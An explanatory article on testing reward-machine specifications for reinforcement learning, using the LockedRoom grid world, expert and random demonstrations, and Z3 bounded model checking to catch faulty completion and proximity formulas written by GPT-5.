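# Testing Reward-Machine Specifications on Expert and Random Demonstrations

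## Reward machines, demonstrations and what is being tested

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that computes the reward for a reinforcement-learning agent. Its state tracks the agent's progress through a task with several steps, and the reward depends on that progress. The machine's logic is explicit, so a designer can check it before training starts. The designer writes down properties that correct logic must have and checks whether they hold on runs of the environment. The designer can get these runs by recording several from an expert policy, which normally completes the task, and several from a random policy, which picks its actions at random. These recordings, called demonstrations, are the test data.

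### Rewards that depend on history

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in an environment by trial and error. At time t the environment is in state sₜ, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment moves to state sₜ₊₁ and returns a number, the reward. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, though the states alone are enough for many purposes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The reward is the agent's only information about what the designer wants, so an error in it can lead the agent to learn the wrong behavior.

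An ordinary reward function looks at one step at a time, and many tasks do not fit that form. If a robot should fetch coffee and then bring it to an office, arriving at the office deserves a reward only when the coffee came first, and the robot's position does not settle whether it did. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, handle such cases with a machine whose state records the relevant part of the past. Let P be a finite set of propositions, statements about the environment that are either true or false at each step, and let 2^P be the set of all subsets of P. A simple reward machine is then a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

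- U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial one, and F is a set of terminal states;
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions now true and gives the next machine state;
- δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

The coffee task needs two non-terminal states. The machine stays in u₀ until the robot has the coffee, then moves to u₁. When the robot reaches the office, the machine moves to a terminal state and gives a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues add decorations that the robot must not break. If the robot steps on one, the machine moves to a terminal state and gives no reward. A reward machine cannot count without limit because it has only finitely many states.

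The machine receives labels instead of the environment's state. A labelling function takes what has just happened in the environment and returns a label, the set of propositions that are true of it. Two trajectories with the same sequence of labels therefore receive the same rewards, however else they differ, and a correct machine will give the wrong rewards if the labels are wrong.

### The LockedRoom example

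MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds, includes a puzzle with six rooms, one of them locked. According to the Farama Foundation's reference page, *Locked Room*, the agent receives its mission as a sentence, for example to get the red key from the green room, unlock the red door and go to the goal. The agent receives a reward only at the goal, and the reward shrinks with the number of steps taken. The page describes the environment as extremely difficult for plain reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since an untrained agent acts more or less at random and will hardly ever open two doors and carry the right key between them.

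*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) also has LockedRoom as its running example. The grid is 19 × 19 cells, and an episode lasts at most 190 steps. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens or unlocks a door) and declare itself done. The Farama Foundation's page marks "drop" as unused, but Potteiger and colleagues keep it in the action space, so an agent that holds the key can put it down.

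They split the task into four subtasks: open the door of the room with the key, pick up the key, unlock and open the locked door, reach the goal. Each subtask i gets two logic formulas. The completion formula ψⁱ is true when the subtask counts as done, and the proximity formula φⁱ is true when the agent counts as near the object in question. These formulas play the part of the propositions in P, and the labelling function evaluates all eight of them on the current state and the current mission. For the first subtask they are

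ψ¹: door_state = open ∨ door_state = −1

φ¹: distance(agent, door) ≤ 1 ∨ door_state = −1

where "∨" means "or", the door is the one to the room named in the mission, and the distance is the number of horizontal plus vertical cells between agent and door. The value −1 needs a word of explanation. The environment's variables take it when an object is missing or hidden, and an agent that stands in a doorway hides the door. A short walk through the door gives the following labels.

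| Step | Where the agent is | door_state | φ¹ | ψ¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | two cells in front of the door | closed | false | false |
| 1 | one cell in front | closed | true | false |
| 2 | same cell, after toggling | open | true | true |
| 3 | in the doorway | −1 | true | true |
| 4 | one cell beyond | open | true | true |
| 5 | two cells beyond | open | false | true |

### Reward machines in a behaviour tree

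Potteiger and colleagues place many small reward machines at the leaves of a behaviour tree, a control structure common in robotics, instead of writing one large machine for the whole task. At every time step, a signal called the tick enters the tree at its root and travels through it depth-first, and each node it reaches returns Success, Running or Failure. Sequence and fallback nodes both tick their children in order, but a sequence node goes on to the next child only after a Success, and a fallback node only after a Failure.

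The root of their tree is a sequence with one branch per subtask, so the tick checks the subtasks in order. Inside a branch, a fallback node first ticks a leaf for the completion formula ψⁱ. If ψⁱ is true, this leaf returns Success and the tick proceeds to the next subtask. If ψⁱ is false, the tick passes to a navigation leaf, which returns Running until φⁱ is true, and then to an interaction leaf, which always returns Running.

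A leaf with a formula outputs a positive reward when the formula turns true and a penalty when it turns false. The agent's reward at each step is the sum of the outputs of the leaves that the tick reached. Leaves that the tick doesn't reach keep their old state and output nothing. At step 5 of the walk above, for example, ψ¹ is true, so the tick doesn't reach the leaf for φ¹ and the agent gets no penalty for leaving the door.

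Each leaf also has an action mask, a list of the actions the agent can take, and the last leaf ticked determines which mask applies. In the first subtask, an agent far from the door gets the navigation mask, which allows left, right and forward, and an agent next to the door gets the interaction mask, which allows left, right and toggle. Once the door is open, the tick moves on to the key. If the agent later drops the key, the completion formula of the second subtask may become false, in which case the agent receives a penalty and the tree returns to that subtask and its masks. Potteiger and colleagues call this construction a masking reward behaviour tree.

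The tree does roughly the same job as a hierarchical reward machine, in which one reward machine calls others. With three subtasks, the tree is larger, with 18 machine states against 13, but it is easier to modify when the task changes. Adding a subtask to the tree takes one more branch at the root, whereas the hierarchical machine needs new edges back to all the earlier states.

In LockedRoom, agents trained with the tree and its masks reached an average success rate of at least 80%, against at most 70% without masks. Agents rewarded only for finishing the task stayed near zero. The penalties can matter just as much. In a task where a robot gripper carries a block to one of two targets, a version that gave each subtask's reward only once, with no penalty and no return, also stayed near zero, while the versions with penalties passed 60%. A completion formula therefore has to identify correctly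 when a subtask is undone, as well as when it is first done.

Omitting one case was enough to make the door formula wrong. GPT-5, the OpenAI language model used in these experiments, first wrote ψ¹ as only "door_state = open". At step 3 of the walk, the agent stands in the doorway and the door's state is −1, so this formula turns false and the agent is penalized for walking through a door it has to walk through. With φ¹ as given above, the tick also runs past the navigation leaf to the interaction leaf, whose mask leaves out "forward", so the agent is stuck in the doorway for the rest of the episode. Potteiger and colleagues caught the fault with their checks before training, and GPT-5 added the missing case when they reported the failure to it.

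### The task, the machine and the specification

The task in LockedRoom is to reach the goal, which a single goal formula g expresses by requiring the agent's position to equal the goal's position. The reward machine encodes one particular route to the goal through eight further formulas, a set of rewards and a set of masks. When GPT-5 wrote the short door formula, the fault was in the reward machine, and g was still correct.

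A specification is a requirement that those formulas must meet over whole trajectories. One of the five that Potteiger and colleagues use requires ψ¹ to be true at some step of every trajectory that ends with the task complete. This requirement is used only to check the machine, and the agent never receives it or earns any reward for meeting it. A specification can be too weak to catch a given fault. For example, the short door formula meets this one because the door counts as open at step 2.

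The formulas are under test, and the recorded trajectories are the test data. As in a software test, the formula is the function, the trajectory is the input and the specification is the assertion about the output. To run the test, one evaluates the formulas on the state at each step of a trajectory, which gives rows of true and false like those in the table, and checks the requirement against those rows. This involves no training. It does not test the policy that produced the trajectory or require an agent to imitate that policy, although "demonstration" often implies imitation elsewhere in machine learning. Potteiger and colleagues rely mainly on a solver that searches through all short trajectories, and they propose demonstrations for environments where nobody has written the rules in a form a solver can use.

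The specifications refer only to g, ψⁱ and φⁱ. They don't cover the size of the rewards or the contents of the masks, so a machine can satisfy every specification and still train an agent badly.

### Machines written by language models

For years, people who used reward machines mostly wrote them by hand, one task at a time, and understood them because they had written them. Language models have changed this in stages. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) had a language model write an automaton that separates label sequences that might earn a reward from those that will not. A separate algorithm uses this automaton as a hint while it learns the reward machine from experience. Because language models can hallucinate, the algorithm ignores an automaton that contradicts the rewards the agent has received,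 or has the model write a new one.

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), the model writes the reward machine itself, the code of the labelling function and a plain English instruction for each machine state. A second model criticises the drafts. This was enough for several tasks, including a simpler task similar to LockedRoom with one key and one door, but others needed human intervention. In one MiniGrid task, the machine did not account for the agent dropping the key after picking it up. Such a machine stays in the "has the key" state while the key lies on the floor, and keeps directing the agent to a step it can no longer carry out. In robot manipulation tasks, the events in the machine were right but the reward values were not, and the robot learned, for example, to grasp an object and leave it where it was. A person rescaled the values. Specifications about formulas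 could expose a fault like the one with the dropped key, but are unlikely to expose one that lies only in the reward values.

Newer models make fewer such mistakes, at least on tasks of moderate size. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) had a language model generate machines for twelve tasks, ten times each, and compared the results with reference machines that experts had written. Of the 120 generated machines, 114 were equivalent to the reference and the other six were malformed, which is the least worrying kind of failure because it is easy to notice. But this check required a correct machine for each task, which a designer using a language model for a new task does not have.

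Parac and Ardon also measured how wrong labels affect training. They used a vision-language model to label images of the scene, and its labels for whether a window was fully open were correct only 59% of the time. On a task that required closing a drawer and a window and locking both, agents succeeded in 53% of episodes with these labels and in 97% with correct ones. Both groups trained with the same expert-written machine, so the labels account for the difference. In LockedRoom, the labelling function reads exact positions and door states, so a label can be wrong only if its formula is wrong.

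## The five specifications and what one trajectory can settle

Potteiger and colleagues check their reward machines against five specifications. Two apply to each subtask's completion formula ψⁱ, two to its proximity formula φⁱ, and one to all the completion formulas together. LockedRoom has four subtasks, so there are 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 checks.

Each specification ranges over both trajectories τ and missions m, because the formulas depend on the mission. The steps of a trajectory run from 0 to T. ψⁱ(t) means that ψⁱ is true at step t, and g(T) means that the trajectory ends with the task complete. The standard logical symbols are ∀ ("for all"), ∃ ("there is"), ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ⇒ ("if … then"). The symbol ∃ᴺ means that there are at least N different trajectories. Potteiger and colleagues print a sign that usually means "exactly N", but they explain it as a check that N distinct solutions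 exist, and it would be strange if an extra solution made a specification false. They set N to 10 for demonstrations.

### Completion formulas

Completion correctness requires that every trajectory that ends with the task complete has made ψⁱ true at some step:

∀τ, m: g(T) ⇒ ∃t ψⁱ(t)

This catches a formula that misses a subtask the agent has completed. Suppose the mission is to get the red key from the green room, but the formula for the second subtask mixes up the colors and tests whether the agent holds a green key. There is no green key, so the formula is never true, and any completed run is a counterexample. In training, the agent would get no reward for picking up the red key, and the tree would never move on to the locked door.

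Completion non-triviality requires N trajectories on which ψⁱ is false from beginning to end:

∃ᴺτ, m: ∀t ¬ψⁱ(t)

This specification catches a formula that is true before the agent has done anything. The door to the key's room starts closed but not locked, so if ψ¹ were "door_state ≠ locked", it would be true at step 0 of every trajectory. The tree would then skip the first subtask and send the agent after a key behind a closed door, with a navigation mask that excludes "toggle". A correct ψ¹ meets the specification easily, since ten runs from different starting positions in which the agent only turns on the spot are enough.

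If a designer loosens a completion formula so that it is true in more states, this can only help with correctness and can only hurt with non-triviality. At the extremes, a formula that is always true passes correctness and fails non-triviality, while one that is never true does the reverse, provided that at least one trajectory completes the task.

But many wrong formulas can pass both checks. Suppose ψ¹, which should be about the first door, is instead "the agent holds the key". This is true at some step of every completed run and never true for an agent that only turns on the spot, so the formula passes.

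### Proximity formulas

Object-proximity correctness requires φⁱ to be true just before ψⁱ turns from false to true:

∀τ, m: ∀t < T: (¬ψⁱ(t) ∧ ψⁱ(t+1)) ⇒ φⁱ(t)

The fault here is a proximity formula that is too strict. An agent opens a door from the cell in front of it, at distance 1. If φ¹ required distance 0 unless the door was hidden, the door would open while the agent still counted as far away, and that trajectory would be a counterexample. In training, the effect would be worse than a lost reward, because the agent would stand in front of the door until the episode ended. An agent that counts as far away has the navigation mask, so it could not toggle the door, and it could not walk through the door while it was closed.

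Potteiger and colleagues found a fault of this kind in the gripper task with two targets. The solver returned a trajectory in which the block reached the target before the proximity formula became true. GPT-5 repaired the formula by raising the distance thresholds.

The same specification also rules out "the agent holds the key" as ψ¹, because the agent can pick up the key several cells away from the door, making ψ¹ true while φ¹ is false.

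Object-proximity non-triviality requires N trajectories on which the agent never counts as near the object:

∃ᴺτ, m: ∀t ¬φⁱ(t)

It catches a proximity formula that is too loose. On a 19 × 19 grid, no two cells are more than 36 steps apart, so "distance ≤ 36" is true everywhere. The agent would then have the interaction mask from the first step. Since this mask leaves out "forward", the agent could only turn in place.

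As with completion, a proximity formula that is always true passes correctness and fails non-triviality, and one that is never true does the reverse. The one dependence between the pairs is that object-proximity correctness holds for any φⁱ if ψⁱ is always true, because ψⁱ then never *turns* true. A pass on proximity therefore means little for a subtask whose completion formula has failed its checks.

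### Persistence and its printed formula

The fifth specification requires N trajectories that complete the task without undoing a finished subtask. Potteiger and colleagues call it Composition Persistence in their table and Non-regressive Maximal Reward elsewhere. The second name refers to the agent collecting the reward for every subtask and never being penalized for undoing one. The specification requires only that such trajectories exist, because an agent can undo a subtask, for example by dropping the key, and still reach the goal.

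Persistence catches a completion formula that turns false while the agent is making progress. GPT-5's short door formula, "door_state = open", passes the other four specifications. It is true when the door opens and false if the agent never goes near the door, and whenever it turns true the agent is at the door or in the doorway. But no agent can reach the key without passing through the doorway, where the formula turns false. So no completed trajectory is a witness, and persistence fails.

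That is the specification in words. The printed formula is different:

∃ᴺτ, m: g(T) ⇒ ∀i ∀t < T: (ψⁱ(t) ⇒ ψⁱ(t+1))

An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. If the agent turns left at every step, the trajectory does not end at the goal, so g(T) is false and the implication is true whatever the completion formulas do. Ten such trajectories from ten different starting positions satisfy the printed specification. Any set of completion formulas therefore passes, including the short door formula and formulas whose values change at random. The specification could fail only in an environment where fewer than ten trajectories end short of the goal.

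The mistake is a common one when people translate sentences into logic. "Every A is B" becomes "for all x, if x is A then x is B", but "some A is B" becomes "there is an x that is A *and* B". The two correctness specifications are of the first form and persistence is of the second, so it should be

∃ᴺτ, m: g(T) ∧ ∀i ∀t < T: (ψⁱ(t) ⇒ ψⁱ(t+1))

The inner implication can stay, since it comes under "for all t".

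The slip is probably confined to the printed table. Potteiger and colleagues report that the solver found persistence unsatisfiable for the short door formula. With the printed version, it would have found an idle trajectory and accepted the formula, so the program they ran must have required completion in some way. The running times are weaker evidence for this. In all five tasks, the persistence check took longer than any non-triviality check. In LockedRoom, it took 438 seconds, compared with 71 for the slowest non-triviality check. Finding a trajectory that completes the task should take longer than finding one that achieves nothing, but persistence also covers all subtasks at once, which would slow it down in any case.

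The slip matters only for runs that miss the goal. If an expert run completes the task, g(T) is true and the two versions give the same answer. If a run falls short of the goal, the printed version accepts it and the corrected version rejects it. Someone who implements the printed formula and includes failed runs in the sample will therefore have a check that almost no run can fail.

Even with the correction, a badly wrong machine can pass all 17 checks. Suppose a language model copies the locked-door formulas from the third subtask into the first. All five specifications still hold, because every completed run opens the locked door, an idle run doesn't, the agent is next to the door when it opens, and the door can stay open until the end. But the tree now begins by sending the agent to the locked door with masks that exclude "pick up", so the agent can never get the key. None of the specifications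 constrains the order of the subtasks. A sixth could do so by requiring that ψ¹ first turns true before ψ² does on every completed trajectory.

### What a sample can prove or refute

The two correctness specifications are universal, meaning they must hold on every trajectory. The two non-triviality specifications and persistence are existential, meaning they need only some number of trajectories of the right kind. What a recorded run can show about a specification depends on which type it is.

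Let Γ be the set of all trajectories that the environment allows, and let D be a finite sample from it. A recorded trajectory is a finite list of states, so one can always check whether it has the property that a specification is about. If a single trajectory in D violates a universal specification, the specification is false, and no further data can change that. If every trajectory in D conforms, Γ may still contain a violation outside D.

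By contrast, D can prove an existential specification but cannot refute it. A witness in D is also a witness in Γ, so the specification holds once D contains enough witnesses, however many other trajectories fail to qualify. If D contains no witness, there may still be many outside it.

| | Universal | Existential |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | completion correctness, object-proximity correctness | completion non-triviality, object-proximity non-triviality, persistence |
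| What one trajectory can do | refute it | prove it (or N trajectories, where N are required) |
| What no finite sample can do | prove it | refute it |
| Error the test invites | missed fault | false alarm |

A missed fault happens when a tester finds no counterexample and accepts a wrong formula, which then goes into training. A false alarm happens when a tester finds no witness and rejects a correct formula. If a language model wrote the formula, it then gets a report of a failure that did not occur and may change the correct formula into a wrong one.

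*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) proves a general version of this asymmetry for runtime monitoring, in which a program observes a system's runs and tries to decide whether a specification holds. If the specification begins with universal quantifiers over the observed runs, no finite observation can confirm it unless it is true of every possible system. If it begins with existential quantifiers, no finite observation can refute it unless it is false of every possible system. The theorem also covers specifications that compare several runs, while each of the five reward-machine specifications applies to a single run.

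A finite sample can prove a universal specification if it contains all of Γ. This is possible in principle in LockedRoom, because the grid is finite and the episodes are short. But with seven actions and 25 steps, the length that Potteiger and colleagues use for their solver, each starting layout has 7²⁵ (about 10²¹) action sequences, which is too many to record. In the gripper tasks, positions are continuous, so even the starting states are too many to list.

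The argument also requires D to be part of Γ, which can fail if the recordings come from a different version of the environment. Potteiger and colleagues propose collecting expert demonstrations under deterministic rules, but some of their agents train in a version where a key the agent has picked up can fall into a neighboring cell with probability 0.05. Results from the deterministic demonstrations still apply to this random version. Because the key may happen not to fall, every deterministic trajectory is also possible there, and a witness or counterexample remains one. Results from recordings made in the random version may not apply to the deterministic one, since a trajectory on which the key falls by itself cannot occur under the deterministic rules.

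The Farama Foundation's page lists six possible colors for each blank in the mission sentence, and Potteiger and colleagues count 36 variants of the task. A universal specification has to hold in all 36, but the N trajectories required by an existential one can, as written, all come from the same variant. Suppose ψ¹ handles the doorway correctly only when the key's room is green. Ten good runs to the green room would prove persistence, even though the agent gets stuck in the doorway whenever that room is another color. Requiring N witnesses for each mission fixes this. With ten witnesses per mission, LockedRoom needs 360 trajectories, so a finite sample can still prove the stronger requirement.

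### Vacuous satisfaction

A sample can also conform to a universal specification for reasons unrelated to the formula under test. The agent that turns left at every step satisfies completion correctness because it never completes the task, and the specification applies only to trajectories that do. Even a thousand such runs would all pass without giving any information about ψⁱ.

This is called vacuous satisfaction. Researchers first studied it systematically in model checking, where a program determines whether a formal model of a system, often a hardware design, satisfies a specification. Beer and colleagues gave the first general treatment in the late 1990s. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi note that when a check fails, a model checker can produce a counterexample for the engineer to study. When a check succeeds, most tools produce nothing, so the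 engineer can't see whether the specification held for the intended reason. They argue that engineers should be suspicious of both the system and the specification even after a successful check.

Under the usual definition, a specification holds vacuously if one can replace some part of it with anything and it still holds, because that part then has no effect on the result. If the part occurs only once, it is enough to try replacing it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the specification harder to satisfy.

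Replacing "∃t ψⁱ(t)" in completion correctness with "false" gives the harder specification "if the task is complete, then false", which means that the task is not complete. A pass is therefore vacuous exactly when no trajectory in the sample completes the task. For object-proximity correctness, replacing φⁱ(t) with "false" shows that a pass is vacuous exactly when ψⁱ never changes from false to true in the sample.

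It is easy to construct a case where this goes badly wrong. Take a sample of runs from a random policy, none of which reaches the goal, and at least ten of which stay away from the objects altogether. Let every completion formula be "false" and let the proximity formulas be correct. Then

- completion correctness passes, because no run completes the task;
- completion non-triviality passes, because the formulas are never true;
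- object-proximity correctness passes, because the formulas never turn true;
- object-proximity non-triviality passes, because of the ten runs that stay away;
- persistence passes in its printed form and fails in the corrected one.

With the printed formula, a machine that can never reward progress would show no violations of the five specifications unless the sample included a completed run. Even one such run would violate completion correctness.

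Not every vacuity is a fault, though. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cite studies in which engineers did not consider all the vacuities found in their designs to be problems, and they warn that a user may wait a long time for results that don't interest her. In persistence, for example, the requirement "if ψⁱ is true now, it is true at the next step" holds vacuously at every step before the agent has finished subtask i, as it should. Likewise, one failed run among nine successful ones does not harm a test of completion correctness.

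For recorded runs, a tester can tell the cases apart by counting how often the left-hand side of the implication was true. This is the number of completed runs for completion correctness, and the number of times ψⁱ turned from false to true for object-proximity correctness. If the count is zero, the tester has no evidence about the formula and should not record a pass. A high count can also be informative. On the short walk through the door, the correct ψ¹ turns true once, when the door opens. The short formula turns true twice, the second time when the agent steps out of the doorway, although nobody has opened the door again.

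## Checking the specifications with a solver

Recorded runs can prove a universal specification only if they include every possible trajectory. Where possible, Potteiger and colleagues use Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research, instead of recordings. They describe the environment's rules as constraints, and the solver searches all trajectories of a fixed length that obey them.

An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints. *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2022) gives an example about clothes: a person must wear a tie or a shirt, must not wear a tie without a shirt, and must not wear both. These constraints are satisfiable, with a shirt and no tie as the solution. Adding "no shirt" leaves no solution, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". A solver can also run out of time before it reaches either answer. Constraints can involve numbers and other kinds of data, so a solver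 can handle grid positions and door states as well as true and false.

### How a check works

The designer first writes the environment's rules as a symbolic model with two parts. I(s₀) describes the states in which a trajectory can start, and R(s, a, s′) is true when action a can take the environment from state s to state s′. For a door in LockedRoom, R includes a constraint such as "if the agent toggles while facing a closed, unlocked door in the next cell, the door is open afterwards". R also needs a constraint that a door stays as it is when nobody toggles it. This constraint is easy to forget, and without it the solver can open the door whenever that helps satisfy the other constraints.

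The next step is to unroll the model, which means making a separate copy of every variable for each time step and requiring neighboring copies to obey R. OCamlPro's *Unrolling and BMC*, a tutorial for Z3, does this for a counter that one can start, stop and reset, so that the variable for the count becomes cnt_0, cnt_1 and so on. Potteiger and colleagues set the horizon H to 25, which gives 25 states with 24 actions between them:

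I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) ∧ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ R(s₂₃, a₂₃, s₂₄)

Any values that satisfy this formula form a trajectory of the model. The colors in the mission are also variables, so a single query covers all 36 variants of LockedRoom. GPT-5 writes each completion and proximity formula as a Python function that returns a Z3 expression, which the program can add directly to the constraints.

To check a universal specification, the program adds its negation. For object-proximity correctness, the negation is that at some step t, ψⁱ(t) is false, ψⁱ(t+1) is true and φⁱ(t) is false. With the faulty φ¹ that requires distance 0 from the door, the solver can satisfy the negation by placing the agent in front of the closed door and setting the action to "toggle". The door then opens while φ¹ is false, and these values are the counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no trajectory of 25 states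 in the model violates the specification.

An existential specification is given to the solver without negation, and a solution is a witness. To get another witness, one adds a constraint excluding the solution already found and runs the solver again. The form of this constraint determines what counts as a different solution. In one of Bjørner's examples, x and y are whole numbers with 1 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ 3. Excluding the values of x already found gives three solutions, while excluding pairs of x and y gives six. Potteiger and colleagues exclude initial states already found, so two trajectories from the same start count as one. This is stricter than the specification, which asks only for N distinct solutions, but it prevents the solver from returning nearly the same run N times.

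The solver rules out many action sequences at once instead of trying each one. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes the procedure for variables that are true or false. The solver guesses a value, works out what follows from it, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It then adds a constraint that rules out the combination of values that caused the contradiction. Suppose the solver finds that the agent cannot enter the key's room at step 6 if the door was closed at step 5. It can then discard every trajectory with this combination, whatever happens at the other steps.

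If a check fails, the program sends GPT-5 a prompt with the formula at fault and a description of the failure. For the two correctness specifications, the prompt also contains the counterexample, including its mission. An existential check fails when the solver finds too few trajectories, so there is no counterexample to include. For persistence, the prompt instead names the first subtask whose completion formula does not stay true. Z3 could supply more detail here by returning an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the constraints that has no solution.

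### A counterexample from the gripper task

PickAndPlace2, the gripper task with two targets, is complete when the block is within 5 cm of the target named in the mission. GPT-5 divided the task into grasping the block and moving it to the target. GPT-5 had to raise its distance thresholds because Z3 found that the block could reach the target before the agent counted as near it.

Thresholds that look reasonable can easily cause this. Suppose the gripper moves 3 cm per step, holds the block at its own position, and counts as near the target within 7 cm, while the block counts as delivered within 5 cm. A block that is 7.5 cm away at one step can then be 4.5 cm away at the next, so it is delivered although the gripper was not near the target just before. With these numbers, the proximity threshold has to be at least 8 cm, the delivery distance plus one step. The fault appears only in runs where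 the block is between 7 and 8 cm away just before delivery, and ten recorded runs might include none of these.

The repair could also have made the threshold too large, which proximity non-triviality guards against. For the final formulas, the solver found the required witnesses in under three seconds per subtask.

### Running times

Potteiger and colleagues report how long each check took on the final, correct formulas for five tasks. Three of these are LockedRoom and the two gripper tasks. The fourth, DoorKey, is a grid with one key and one locked door. The fifth, DroneSupplier, is a grid taken from a map of a simulated neighborhood, in which the agent gets a key from one of six boxes and opens one of six doors.

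| Task | Checks | Slowest check (seconds) | All checks (seconds) | Longest episode (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 13 | 32 | 186 | 500 |
| LockedRoom | 17 | 438 | 1,699 | 190 |
| DroneSupplier | 13 | 476 | 1,701 | 500 |
| PickAndPlace | 9 | 11 | 39 | 100 |
| PickAndPlace2 | 9 | 60 | 91 | 100 |

The 61 checks took about an hour in total. The fastest took 0.36 seconds, and 42 took less than a minute. Potteiger and colleagues attribute the long times in LockedRoom and DroneSupplier to the larger number of task variants. These times do not include writing the symbolic models.

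Each Z3 check had a limit of 900 seconds, which none reached. If one had, the program would have treated the formula as correct, on the grounds that violations that are hard to find are unlikely to spoil training. That argument is weak because solving time depends heavily on the form of the constraints. Potteiger and colleagues told GPT-5 to avoid Manhattan and Euclidean distances because these can slow the solver considerably when positions are continuous. A formula that is slow to check can still have a fault that the agent meets in every episode. For an existential specification, a timeout means that the solver has not found enough witnesses, which is no reason to assume that they exist.

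### What a horizon of 25 leaves open

Biere and others proposed this method, called bounded model checking, in 1999, and chip makers soon adopted it to look for errors in their designs. In an example from the survey by Biere and colleagues, two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. The state 00 means neither is using it, 10 and 01 mean one is, and 11 means both are. The system starts in 00, and a faulty rule allows it to go from 10 to 11. A search limited to one step finds no error, but a two-step search returns the counterexample 00, 10, 11.

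A completeness threshold is a bound large enough that finding no violation within it proves there is none at all. For a property that every state should have, it is enough to search as many steps as there are in the shortest path to the farthest reachable state. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, point out that such a threshold can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether the specification holds.

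In LockedRoom, 24 actions are too few to reach every state. Opening all six doors and carrying the key to a far corner, for example, takes many more. But the step limit gives a complete bound without any calculation. Episodes last at most 190 steps, so a search of that length would cover everything that can happen in one. The limit is 500 steps for DoorKey and DroneSupplier and 100 for the gripper tasks.

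The formula grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. In 2003, Biere and colleagues reported that bounded model checking typically outperformed the older methods up to 60 or 80 steps. Solvers have improved since then, but Potteiger and colleagues give results only for H = 25.

The short horizon matters most for completion correctness, which applies only to trajectories that complete the task. If the shortest solution for a layout takes 40 actions, no trajectory of 25 states reaches the goal, and the check passes vacuously for that layout. The persistence check gives some reassurance if it requires completion, as it should, because its witnesses then prove that the agent can finish in time from at least some starting states.

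The short horizon can cause false alarms for existential specifications. In a larger building where every solution takes at least 30 actions, persistence would fail at H = 25 even if the formulas were correct. Failing to find a witness rules one out only for the length searched.

### Choosing the starting state

The solver chooses the initial state as well as the actions, so it can complete more of the task in 25 states than it could from a typical start. For example, it can place the agent next to the right door, with the key just behind it, and use the remaining steps for the rest of the task.

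If I(s₀) allowed every state, including those in the middle of an episode, the bound would not matter for object-proximity correctness. This specification compares only consecutive states, so if no single step from any state violates it, no trajectory of any length does. However, the solver could then also start from states that no episode can reach and report a violation that can never occur.

Completion correctness depends on the whole history, so the check does not work if the solver starts in the middle of an episode. Suppose the agent has opened the first door, fetched the key, closed the door behind it and entered the room with the goal. If the solver starts from this state, the agent can walk to the goal while ψ¹ stays false, which looks like a counterexample to a correct formula. The correct LockedRoom formulas passed this check, so the solver cannot have been free to start from such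 states.

Induction, which Biere and colleagues also describe, can remove the bound here. It requires an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can make false. For the third subtask, unlocking the door to the goal's room, one can add a variable b that becomes true when ψ³ first does and then stays true. A suitable invariant is "if this door is open or the agent is in the goal's room, then b is true". The proof takes three checks:

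- At the start, the door is locked and the agent is outside, so the invariant holds.
- If it holds in some state, it holds after any one step. Opening the door makes ψ³ and therefore b true, and the agent can enter the room only through the open door, when b is already true.
- The goal is inside the room, so whenever the agent is at the goal, b is true. This is completion correctness.

Each of these checks involves at most two neighboring states, but together they cover episodes of any length. Finding the invariant is difficult, and people usually have to do it by hand.

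Other model checkers, such as nuXmv, need no bound and can prove or refute properties over runs of any length. *BehaVerify*, by Serbinowski and Johnson, translates behaviour trees into input for nuXmv. They tested five pairs of properties on the controller of an underwater robot. With their best encoding, each pair took less than four seconds even in the largest version of the controller, but with another encoding of the same tree, one pair took 323 seconds. This kind of check needs variables with finitely many values, which the grid tasks have and the gripper tasks do not.

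### When the model differs from the environment

The solver checks the symbolic model, so its results apply to the environment only as far as the two agree. Potteiger and colleagues built the MiniGrid model to match the true deterministic rules. They conclude that the verified specifications hold during training for trajectories of length H. In the random version, where the key can fall by itself, witnesses remain valid, but a proof that no trajectory violates a specification no longer covers every possible trajectory.

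The model for the gripper tasks is an abstraction of a physics simulation. If it allows everything the simulation does and more, proofs of universal specifications carry over, but a counterexample may be a movement that the real gripper cannot make. If it leaves out some real movements, proofs may not carry over. Potteiger and colleagues say only that the model does not fully capture the environment, so neither proofs nor counterexamples are certain to carry over. They add that the resulting machines improved training, which is good evidence that the formulas are useful but weak evidence that no trajectory violates them.

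Even an exact model of the environment leaves out the action masks. The solver can therefore choose any action the rules allow, including one the tree would exclude at that point. A witness for persistence proves that the task can be completed without undoing a subtask, but an agent that must obey the masks may be unable to follow the same route.

### Comparing and combining the two methods

Course notes from the University of Washington describe the choice between testing and bounded model checking as a trade-off between effort and the strength of the resulting claim. For reward machines, it looks like this:

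| | Solver | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | the environment's rules written as constraints | an environment that runs, an expert policy and a random policy |
| Covers | all trajectories of 25 states that the model allows, in every mission | the recorded trajectories, which can be as long as a full episode |
| Guarantees if a universal specification passes | no violation within the horizon, if the model is right and the solver finishes | no violation in the recordings |
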